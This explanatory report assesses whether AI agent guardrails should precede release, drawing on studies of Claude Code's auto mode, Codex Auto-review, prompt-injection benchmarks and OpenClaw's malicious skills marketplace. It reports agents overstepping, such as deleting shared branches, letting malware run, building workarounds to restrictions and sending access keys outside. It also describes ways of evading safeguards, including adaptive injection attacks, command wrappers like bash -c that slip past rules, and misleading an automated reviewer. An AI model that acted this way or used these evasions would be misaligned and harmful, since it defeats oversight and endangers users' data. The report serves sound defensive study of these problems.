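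A test compared Caper with six existing systems, including auto mode, on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool destroyed a file. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the tasks with no approval step, 62.7% with auto mode and 7.8% with Caper. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command, so the test could measure the false-alarm rate, which is missing from Anthropic's study. Auto mode wrongly blocked 3.9% of the harmless versions and Caper blocked 1.0%. On a broader set of 682 tasks, harm fell from 19.7% to 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper.

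In this comparison, auto mode's agent and classifier both ran on other companies' models, so it was not quite the product Anthropic sells. Wu and colleagues also designed both Caper and the set of 102 tasks, and neither task set included an attacker who adapts to Caper. But when they replaced the classifier in Claude Code with Caper and kept the same models, harm on the 102 tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, which is good evidence that seeing a command's effects helps.

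### Attackers who plant instructions

Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection against Claude Code 2.1.205 and OpenAI's coding agent Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's own automatic reviewer, 5.83% of attempts succeeded.

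By a rule of thumb for rare events, 720 attempts with no successes make a true success rate above about 0.4% unlikely. But repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent tests, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises that upper limit to about 4%.

The result is also weak evidence about auto mode itself, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with auto mode and all other approval checks off. There is better evidence for the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's product, which cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated that reviewer. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection, which left out the protections in both companies' browser products.

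Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious software package whose installation looks like a normal step in the project. Later that month, Willison (2026) relayed an outside researcher's account of an attack in which auto mode allowed malware to start and then, in a few runs, blocked the agent's attempt to shut it down. He and the researcher both concluded that an agent exposed to attackers should run in a sandbox.

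Trajectory Labs had developed its attacks against an older Claude model, so they were not adapted to any of the systems in the test. Real attackers can see what fails and adjust. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences on five models against attacks that adapt in this way, and found that tests with fixed attacks often greatly overstate protection. In the most extreme case, a classifier that had blocked every fixed attack let 28% of the adapted ones through. Most of the defences either were insecure or made the agent much less useful. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also reports that some defences that did well on fixed tests failed against up to half of the adapted attacks.

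These results match an earlier one. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that another team tested twelve published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had reported attack success rates near zero.

Defences that don't depend on a model's judgement have done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against more than 20,000 attacks from an attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code checked the model's answers before they reached the user, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Ma and colleagues likewise found that some defences held up, especially those that restrict what the agent may do.

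Narisetty and colleagues ran a small test of one such defence, Progent, which checks each tool call against fixed rules. It cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to the defence did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They tested only one small model and one type of adapted attack, and they say the result is consistent with rules being harder to beat but doesn't establish it.

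Newer models have not closed the gap. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) found that the most robust model it tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the largest budget. A pass mark for a gated release therefore means little without a specified number of attacker attempts. In a joint release that relies on a model-layer guardrail, the harm a persistent attacker can do depends on the environment limits and permissions.

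### What guardrails cost

Reviewing an agent's actions before they run seems to reduce the amount of work it finishes only slightly. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested their own company's guardrail, which checks each tool call in advance and can ask the agent to revise its plan. Four models worked through 400 scenarios involving payments, health records, email, databases and system administration. The guardrail cut the share of runs with an unsafe action by about a third, from 10.6% to 7.1%. It wrongly flagged about 2% of actions.

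The paper reports no measurable loss in task completion, but it gives two incompatible figures for the completion rate. The rate is 70 to 71% in every condition in the text, but 34 to 38% in a chart caption. If the lower range is right, the agents were failing at most tasks, which left less useful work for a guardrail to disrupt. Even with 1,600 runs per condition, the test could easily have missed a loss of two percentage points.

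The benefit also varied by model. With the full guardrail, GPT-5.2's unsafe runs fell from 8.0% to 4.4%, while GPT-5.3's fell only from 16.8% to 14.0%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a simpler check of only the agent's written reply worked better than the full guardrail. So a developer that switches its agent to a new model can't assume the old test results still apply.

Rules written in ordinary code may even help agents finish their work. Hong and colleagues ran three benchmarks with and without their symbolic guardrails. The agents were an airline's customer service agent (τ²-Bench), an in-car voice assistant (CAR-bench) and a medical records assistant (MedAgentBench). The agent's instructions included the full rules in both conditions, but only the guardrails enforced them.

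| Benchmark and model | Runs that broke a rule, no guardrails | Tasks completed, no guardrails | Tasks completed, with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The gains on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench were statistically significant, but those on the 50 airline tasks were not. A second version of the medical agent, with more general tools and no guardrails, completed 64% of its tasks, which was not significantly different from the guarded agent's rate. The safest reading is that the guardrails did not make the agents less useful. Hong and colleagues suggest that guardrails may help because a blocked agent is told which rule it broke and can try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result.

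With the guardrails on, no run broke any of these rules. This was guaranteed, because the code that defined a violation also blocked it. The result doesn't cover rules that code can't enforce, such as a ban on making things up. When simulated users tried to talk the medical agent into breaking a rule, it did so in 62% of the runs without guardrails, and a firm refusal is most useful in such cases. But all three agents had a narrow job and a short list of tools. Such rules are much harder to write for an agent that can do anything on a computer.

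Restrictions on the whole environment have larger drawbacks. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks under security policies like those of large companies. The strictest policy limited internet access to a fixed list of about 200 sites, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Every agent's completion rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in completion rate but the largest rise in cost. The researchers also read 200 restricted runs of a different agent on two of the tasks, and traced almost all of the extra cost to the agent building workarounds.

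Seven of the tasks were impossible under the policy. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. About five-sixths of the additional failures came from 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked under the policy. On the remaining 50, success fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. A developer can tell these two groups apart before involving any agent or customer, by replaying known solutions under the restrictions.

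Davidovich and colleagues measured how much the restrictions hindered the agents, but not how much harm they prevented. They also deliberately did not tailor the list of sites to the tasks, and the agents got no explanation when something failed. Hong's rules were fitted to the agent's job, and the agent got an explanation for each refusal. This probably accounts for part of the difference in results, and it suggests that developers can make limits hinder agents less by tuning them. Within days, a preview would expose a gap like the hotel chain forgotten from the travel agent's list.

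Other strong guardrails also have drawbacks. Narisetty and colleagues cite results for CaMeL, a system that separates the agent's plan from the untrusted text it reads. It completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as much text processing. In Wu's broader set of tasks, Caper reduced harm by 13 points, but the share of tasks completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%, because the agent declined or paused more often. On the tasks with hidden harm, safe completion rose from 17.6% to 60.8%, since a blocked agent could often find a safe way to do the job. Whether a guardrail reduces safe completion therefore depends a good deal on how often the unguarded agent would have caused harm.

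### When the guardrail arrives

The argument for releasing first is that guardrails improve with use. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *LiSA*, using a guardrail that turns users' reports of its mistakes into written rules. Over a series of simulated days, its average score on three benchmarks rose from 0.818 to 0.962, where 1 is perfect and both missed harms and needless refusals lower the score. When a fifth of the reports were wrong, it still reached 0.917. But the feedback came from test cases with known answers, which a developer could collect before launch. Testers would find it harder to supply a particular company's own rules, and Kim and colleagues give the variety of such rules as a main reason for learning during use.

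One comparison varies timing, but only within a single task. Wu and colleagues tested several systems, including YoloFS, which shows the agent what a command has changed after it runs and leaves the agent to undo any damage, and Caper, which decides before the changes become permanent. Of the 102 tasks with hidden harm, 35.3% ended in harm with YoloFS and 7.8% with Caper. YoloFS ran in different software, so part of the difference may have another cause. The result is some evidence against relying on repair, but a command takes seconds, while a developer who releases a feature before its guardrails may leave users unprotected for months.

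All these tests compare a guardrail with no guardrail or with a different one, and none randomises when users get the guardrail. A developer would have to give the same feature to two randomly assigned groups, one with the guardrail from the first day and the other with the guardrail eight weeks later. It could then count the harm in each group during those eight weeks and see whether the second group turned the guardrail off more often once both groups had it. The second measurement would test Collingridge's claim that habits make late control difficult, which none of these studies addresses. Anthropic could have run a related experiment when it made auto mode the default for some customers before others, but it divided them by subscription plan, so any difference between the groups could reflect who buys which plan.

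## Usage records from coding agents whose guardrails changed after launch

Usage records can't replace that experiment, because most users chose their own guardrails. But the records cover months of real work. Those for Claude Code are unusually detailed because Anthropic changed the agent's main guardrail while people were using it.

### From prompts to a classifier

Anthropic thought Claude Code could launch with only approval prompts because the typical user was a developer, who can read shell commands and knows which ones delete files. Users developed approval fatigue within weeks.

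In October 2025, Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that limits which files the agent's commands can change and which servers they can contact. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the sandbox needs both limits because an agent that can contact any server could send out the user's private keys, and one that can change any file could tamper with the system to escape the sandbox and regain network access. Commands within these limits run without a permission prompt, and Claude Code notifies the user only when the agent tries to exceed them. In Anthropic's internal use, this cut permission prompts by 84%.

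But the sandbox was optional. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, calls it safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. Users could also avoid prompts by starting the agent in bypass mode, which skips nearly all permission checks without replacing them.

Anthropic meant auto mode as a compromise. The dates below come from Anthropic's announcements and release notes and, for July and September, from Ishikawa's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026) and Aleinikov's *Claude Code Modes Compared* (2026).

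| Date | Change to Claude Code | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Approval prompts for edits, commands and network use | On by default |
| October 2025 | Sandbox | Optional preview |
| March 2026 | Auto mode on the Team plan | Optional preview |
| May 2026 | Auto mode on the Pro plan | Optional |
| July 2026 | Auto mode opens to customers of cloud providers | Optional |
| 14 August 2026 | Auto mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans | On by default |
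| By late September 2026 | Auto mode on every plan | On by default |

The last step has exceptions. For example, scripts that run the agent without an interactive session still start in manual mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Auto mode is a guardrail, but it also gives the agent more freedom. Previewing it for nearly five months before making it the default was prudent for users who read each command, since it meant less supervision for them, but it delayed a better guardrail for users who approved everything. In March, Anthropic aimed auto mode at people who would otherwise bypass the checks, and called it "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. By August, the company was comparing auto mode with how typical users behave. Users who had set another default could keep it, but careful reviewers who had never changed the original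 setting had to switch back.

### How auto mode handles an action

In a case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a developer asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and deleted those that matched a pattern. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in auto mode, a proposed action goes through up to four steps.

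1. Claude Code checks the action against any rules that the user or employer has written. A rule can allow the action, refuse it or require a prompt, and a match usually settles the matter. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one that lets any Python program run, because they would let the riskiest commands skip review.
2. If no rule applies, Claude Code allows the agent to read files and to edit those in the project folder, apart from some sensitive settings files. Developers can usually inspect and reverse such edits with version control.
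3. A classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands and web requests. A fast first pass answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second pass reasons through the case before deciding.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

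The classifier should block the branch deletion, because the request was vague and the developer may have meant only the branches on their own machine. If the developer had asked for that exact deletion, the classifier would normally allow it. Anthropic's settings guide makes an exception for sending private data outside, which the classifier must block even if the developer asks for it.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the contents of files or web pages, so instructions planted there can't reach it directly. A separate scan checks what the agent reads for planted instructions and warns the agent if it finds any.

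Anthropic tested the first version on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second pass reduced this to 0.4%. But the second pass also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 actions in which the agent had overstepped during employees' real work. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both passes could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed.

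In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague request as permission. It can also miss hidden side effects, as in a case from Wu and colleagues where a database update the user had requested also deleted three tables.

The 52 cases matter for the order of release because a developer can't easily invent them. An agent has to do something dangerous during real work, and somebody has to record it. But all 52 came from Anthropic's own staff, so the company didn't need a public launch to collect them.

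### What the approval rates show

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, it reported 97%. Users may have been paying less attention, or better models may have been proposing fewer bad commands. Some users had also moved to auto mode and no longer saw most prompts, which could have shifted the figure either way.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they are willing to say no. This rate isn't quite comparable to the rejection rate for individual commands, because people often reject a plan when they want something different. Still, it suggests that users give more thought to approving a whole task than to approving yet another command after dozens of similar requests.

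Users' settings are stronger evidence, because they show people removing the guardrail. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% whose rules, such as one allowing all Python commands, in practice allowed nearly anything. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which skips the prompts that had been on by default since launch.

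Some of this is a change in how people supervise the agent. The Decoder, a technology news site, citing an earlier Anthropic study, reported that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. Anthropic's engineers found that experienced users did so roughly twice as often but also interrupted the agent more, watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong. This can be sensible if the user notices the problem in time. Longer runs make that harder, and the longest ones grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*.

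*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The code may have improved over that time, and reviewing finished code isn't the same as approving a command. But software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time.

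Fatigue is only part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given the user enough information; some reports fell into both groups. A prompt to run a setup script, for instance, doesn't show what the script contains, so even an attentive user would probably approve it. Showing fewer prompts wouldn't supply the missing information, and a developer could have noticed that it was missing before launch by reading the prompts.

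### Harm in flagged sessions

To estimate how much harm got through, which approval rates don't measure, Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity ran from 0 to 10, with 7 standing for damage such as deleting rows from a live business database. Harm at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

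Auto mode was still optional then, so its users had chosen to turn it on. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand, and at launch it recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. If people followed this advice, agents in manual sessions had access to more live systems, and those sessions would contain more serious harm even if the two guardrails worked equally well. There is probably some bias the other way too, because auto mode lets the agent work for longer, which gives it more chances to do damage.

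The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 60 of them with serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 950 manual sessions and 2,500 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share would be 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode, even though the risk was the same. This could happen if, say, the systems also flagged dangerous attempts that auto mode had blocked.

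A model did the grading, and if it resembles the classifier, it may miss the same harmful actions, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. People could check for this by grading a sample without knowing which mode each session used. Anthropic also doesn't report the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

The direction of the result is still believable, because it agrees with the controlled study in which paid testers refused only about one in seven dangerous commands. The size of the gap is much less certain. Anthropic could improve the estimate by comparing the same accounts before and after 14 August, when the new default moved many people who hadn't chosen auto mode into it.

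### Cowork began with a virtual machine

Claude Cowork's users mostly do office work, so Anthropic didn't expect them to judge a command such as `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes temporary files throughout a folder. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) supports this reasoning, concluding that prompts showing the raw command let technical users judge the action but typically not anyone else.

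The first version of Cowork ran inside a virtual machine. The agent could see only the folder the user had selected and its own settings folder, and the user's passwords stayed outside the virtual machine. Claude Code's sandbox depends on a program outside it that decides which commands the limits apply to, and a tired user or a planted instruction could get that program to exempt a command. Cowork's original design had no program that could grant such exemptions.

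This design also needed changes after launch. Cowork became unusable if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main program out of the virtual machine and left only the code the agent runs in it. Anthropic also moved out some connectors, which link the agent to other software, because they were hard to audit and some had to work with programs on the user's computer. Anthropic says moving the main program had little effect on security, since the virtual machine still controls which files and servers the code the agent runs can reach.

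Companies' security teams complained that the barrier containing the agent also blocked their monitoring software. Administrators can now export logs of what the agent did, but they still can't watch it live. Neither a startup failure nor a monitoring gap by itself lets the agent do more damage, so both were safer to discover after launch than users approving dangerous commands.

### Flaws that surfaced later

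Outsiders also found security flaws in both products. One flaw let a planted file make Cowork upload documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic fixed it by adding a checkpoint inside the virtual machine. The checkpoint passes requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry that machine's own session key, so an attacker's key no longer works.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported several flaws in Claude Code. Three let a project folder run code before the user had agreed to trust it, because Claude Code processed input from the folder before asking. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing that input.

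In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code ordinary-looking instructions that included a request to send access keys to an outside server. Claude Code sent the keys in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, a classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic would have prevented this. Claude Code had a sandbox with both kinds of limit by then, but users had to turn it on.

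Auto mode's rules have changed repeatedly since the preview began. *Claude Code v2.1.182 to v2.1.183 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) reports that an update in June 2026, three months in, added blocks on commands that destroy unsaved code changes or cloud infrastructure. Later versions added many more, such as a block on disabling tests that guard security features. Anthropic has also loosened some rules. Early versions blocked the agent from sending changes directly to a project's main branch, but current ones generally allow it. A developer could have listed most of the dangers before launch, including obvious ones like destroying a company's servers. Usage data is probably more helpful for finding rules that are too strict.

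Anthropic's engineers noticed that the standard isolation software held up throughout, while the parts they had written themselves failed. A developer can therefore build a fairly dependable boundary before launch from components that other people have attacked for years. Any code the developer adds needs outside testing, which a preview can begin but may not complete.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs in a sandbox by default. It can edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it must ask before using the network or going beyond the folder. Users found these requests tiresome too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file gave Codex standing permission to launch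 another copy of itself without restrictions. A sandbox reduces the number of prompts, but people can still tire of the remaining ones and remove them.

In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, which sends these requests to a second agent instead of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes the reviewer without granting the agent new permissions, because the sandbox's limits stay the same. The reviewer reads the conversation, including what the agent's tools returned, and can look up missing facts. It therefore has more context than Anthropic's classifier but is also more exposed to planted instructions. If the reviewer refuses a request, the agent must find a safer way or ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, stop the agent's current turn.

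Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person in manual mode. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way in four of those seven cases, which left three interruptions for the user. This is a 240-fold reduction, compared with OpenAI's general figure of about 200-fold. The reviewer's workload was manageable only because the sandbox had already handled 93% of the actions.

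Auto-review approves about 99% of requests, a higher rate than Claude Code's users. It also refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections in OpenAI's artificial test cases, so its high approval rate mostly reflects how many ordinary requests are harmless. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer is inattentive.

OpenAI's testers still found ways to mislead the reviewer, and the reviewer doesn't detect harm that the agent does inside the sandbox. OpenAI also didn't measure how many of the test cases a person would have refused, so its results don't show how much safety users gain or lose by switching from manual approval.

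### Would a preview have revealed approval fatigue?

The history of these products suggests that developers can design environment limits before launch, but that the weakness of approval prompts becomes clear only in use. The first claim holds up fairly well. Cowork had a virtual machine in its first version, and Claude Code's sandbox relies on isolation features of macOS and Linux. The basic design required no data from users. Cowork is not an independent test, though, because Anthropic built it after its experience with Claude Code, which may have influenced the choice of a virtual machine.

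The claim about prompts is weaker. Security researchers had described approval fatigue before they applied the term to agents, so Anthropic could have expected it. But the company couldn't know in advance how quickly it would set in or how many people would turn the prompts off.

A limited preview could have measured how quickly refusals fall during a session. A trial with 210 people, half tested early in a session and half late, would have about an 80% chance of detecting a drop in refusals as large as the one in the August study, from 17% to 5%. But the developer would have to plant dangerous commands, as Anthropic did in that study. If the developer only counted approvals, it would find a 93% approval rate and might conclude that users were happy with the agent.

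Slower changes are harder to catch in a short preview. The Decoder describes an increase in automatic approval over roughly 750 sessions. At five sessions per working day, that would take about seven months, and an eight-week preview would cover only the first 200 sessions. The developer's own staff could provide the longer record if they had been using the agent for long enough.

Claude Code began as a limited research preview in February 2025 and became generally available that May. If approval fatigue appeared within weeks of the February release, Anthropic could have seen it before the wider launch. It didn't release the sandbox until October. To delay the wider launch based on the preview, Anthropic would have needed a pass mark, such as a minimum share of planted commands that users refuse after 50 prompts.

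## Case reports of agents released before their guardrails

Anthropic and OpenAI can study their coding agents through usage records. OpenClaw, the open-source agent from the gym-booking case, runs on its owners' machines, so most of the evidence about it comes from security companies, journalists and its creator, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. Their reports can show how a harm happened and how long it took to add the missing guardrail, but they are weak evidence of how often such harm occurs.

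OpenClaw released three features that were each missing a different guardrail: an agent that runs commands on its owner's computer, a public marketplace for add-ons, and an agent that several people could share. The repairs took from a week to most of a year, and one is still optional.

### From an experiment to 250,000 stars

OpenClaw first appeared on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in November 2025, according to the blogger gtpooniwala. NVIDIA's *What OpenClaw Agents Mean for Every Organization* reports that the project passed 100,000 stars in January 2026 and 250,000 by March, more than any other software project. Stars are bookmarks, so these figures show interest rather than use. In mid-February, Fort wrote in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that millions of people were running OpenClaw but very few were checking it for security flaws. His company, which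 sells automated checks, had found 15 flaws.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | First version on GitHub |
| 2 February 2026 | First large count of malicious add-ons |
| By 9 February 2026 | The marketplace starts scanning add-ons |
| 15 May 2026 | OpenClaw publishes its security plan |
| End of August 2026 | Version 2.0, with a new sandbox that is off by default |
| September 2026 | Results of an outside audit; a version for companies opens for pilots |
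| November 2026 | OpenAI describes the controls it puts around such agents |

Once the open-source code was public, anyone could copy and run it, so Steinberger could not limit the number of users the way a company can limit a preview to 1,000 accounts. But he and his fellow developers still chose the default settings and controlled the marketplace.

### A marketplace without checks

OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, are small packages built around a file of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. The agent reads and follows the instructions when it needs the skill. Most users get skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. In its first months, ClawHub did not scan skills for malicious content.

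VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, published the first large count in *From Automation to Infection* on 2 February 2026. It had analysed just over 3,000 skills and found hundreds with malicious characteristics. Some were only careless, for example with passwords written into the code, while others were built to steal data or take over the computer. One publisher accounted for 314 malicious skills, about a tenth of all those analysed.

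One of the 314 packages supposedly provided financial data from Yahoo. It contained almost no code and was harmless until someone followed its instructions, and no antivirus program flagged it. The instructions required users to install another program first. On Windows, this was a file in a password-protected archive. On a Mac, it was a disguised script that downloaded Atomic Stealer, a known program that collects passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

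OpenClaw responded quickly, and by 9 February ClawHub was sending skills to VirusTotal, as Underhill (2026) reported in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*. According to OpenClaw's announcement, a language model reads each skill's whole package and summarises what it would do, including any programs it tells people to download. ClawHub approves skills that the model judges benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily, in case a publisher makes a harmless one harmful.

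This guardrail would probably have prevented most of the harm from that publisher, since the same scanner identified all 314 skills as malicious. ClawHub could not have had this exact guardrail at launch, because VirusTotal had only just added support for OpenClaw skills to its scanner. But cruder checks were available, and they required no data from users. The publisher's skills all required the user to download and run a program from an untrusted site, and a few lines of code could have held such skills for a person to review. A limit of five skills per new account would have held back 309 of the 314, at least until the publisher opened more accounts.

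Later attackers could also adapt to the scanner, as they did to the classifiers in the controlled tests. OpenClaw warned from the start that scanning would miss a skill whose harmful part is an ordinary sentence addressed to the agent. In June, more than four months after scanning began, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more malicious skills, including two that steal data from Macs. This doesn't show that the scanner failed, because nobody has published how many malicious skills it blocked in those months.

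The scanner also flagged harmless skills. In a post from around the end of April, OpenClaw reports closing more than 700 moderation cases on ClawHub in a month. About 460 were appeals from authors whose skills had been wrongly marked as suspicious. Developers find this kind of problem more easily after launch, and a wrong warning on a harmless skill does little damage in the meantime.

Carelessly written skills are a separate problem. According to TechInformed, the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills and rated 283 of them, about 7%, as critical because they exposed passwords or access keys. The developers may not have meant any harm. A scanner can flag such a skill, but someone still has to rewrite it.

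### Commands on the owner's computer

VirusTotal points out that OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, so an attack can reach practically everything on the owner's machine. In *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, Li, Li and Li (2026) call such agents insecure by default because they combine untrusted inputs, independent action, add-ons and privileged access in a single loop. An error or attack at any point in the loop can affect everything the agent has access to.

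The record of what went wrong is less precise here than for the marketplace. Help Net Security's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI* lists software flaws, misconfigured installations that strangers could reach over the internet, and susceptibility to prompt injection, but gives no number of people harmed. People whose passwords are stolen can rarely tell which program leaked them, so many victims may not know that an agent was involved.

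SecurityWeek reports that an outside firm released SecureClaw, a free tool that runs 55 checks on an OpenClaw installation and tightens its settings. But the people who install it would probably have turned on the sandbox anyway.

In May 2026, OpenClaw published its security plan, *Where OpenClaw Security Is Heading*, which separates finished work from work in progress and research. It covers three weaknesses in how the agent handles commands, files and web addresses.

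The first concerns rules about which commands the agent may run. A rule might forbid `rm`, the command that deletes files. If the agent instead ran `bash -c "rm -rf ~/something"`, a simple check would examine only `bash`, which starts another shell, and allow the deletion. OpenClaw now checks each command wrapped this way and highlights it in the approval prompt, so the user can see that something is about to be deleted.

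Another weakness is in how the agent visits websites. OpenClaw used to look up an address to check that it was safe, then look it up again to fetch the page. Between the two lookups, an attacker who controlled the address could redirect it to a machine inside the owner's network. To prevent this, OpenClaw can send traffic through a proxy, a program that checks the destination as it connects. But the owner has to configure the proxy, and some programs can bypass it.

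File access had a similar gap. Code meant to write in one folder could write in another, for example through a link that pointed elsewhere. OpenClaw collected its safe file operations in a shared library that blocks such writes. According to the plan, the library is not a sandbox, because an add-on with permission to run any command can still do whatever those commands allow.

Security engineers knew about all three kinds of flaw long before AI agents existed. OpenClaw's developers could have looked for them before the project had a quarter of a million GitHub stars, although outside reports helped them find where the flaws occurred in the code. According to the plan, OpenClaw's users also get approval fatigue and turn the prompts off after a few minutes, much as many of Claude Code's users did.

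These repairs narrowed specific gaps but left the sandbox off by default. Version 2.0 came out at the end of August 2026 with a new sandbox for untrusted code. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, reports that this sandbox was also off by default and that the new password store did not encrypt passwords on disk. Nine months after its first release, OpenClaw was still following a release-first approach to sandboxing.

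There are two plausible reasons. The first is that Steinberger designed OpenClaw for one trusted person per agent, and a sandbox gets in the way of an assistant meant to use that person's files and programs. He writes that some of the earlier hardening already took features away from ordinary users. The second, which is Collingridge's, is that a great many people had set up OpenClaw with full access to their machines by August, and a strict new default would have broken some of those setups. Nobody has published figures on how many users turn the sandbox on or what stops working when they do, so it is hard to know which reason matters more.

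A sandbox enabled from the first day would have limited the damage from a hijacked agent, but it would not have prevented all the harm in these reports. The fake Yahoo skill could ask the user to run the harmful program, and a sandbox around the agent can't block a command the user runs outside it. It would also have done little for the customer who lost a place on the gym's waiting list, because the agent caused that harm through the booking system, which it needed to access to do its job.

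### From one owner to several users

An agent with one user doesn't need a way to tell people apart, but companies and universities wanted to give OpenClaw to many people. The United Nations University describes how one of its teams prepared OpenClaw for groups such as students and hackathon participants. The team writes that "OpenClaw has no authentication", so they built a sign-in system and gave each user a separate, restricted workspace.

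If several people share one unmodified agent, each can use all its tools. Suppose a small firm connects an agent to its group chat and accounts folder. A temporary worker in the chat can then ask for the payroll file, and the agent has no rule against sharing it. Steinberger says this is by design, not a hidden flaw, and advises companies to set up separate agents and passwords for people they trust to different degrees.

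*Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study, tested agents without this separation. By Steinberger's account, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found "ugly failures". He objects that they gave the agents administrator rights, disabled guardrails and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what users normally get. *Agents of Chaos* later gained a short note stating that guardrails had been disabled.

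His objection is partly right. A test with administrator rights and disabled guardrails can't show how the standard product behaves. But running without a sandbox was not an unusual choice by the researchers, because new users don't have one either. A fairer test would have run the same attacks on agents with OpenClaw's default settings and on agents with its recommended settings. The difference in results would directly measure how much less safe the defaults are.

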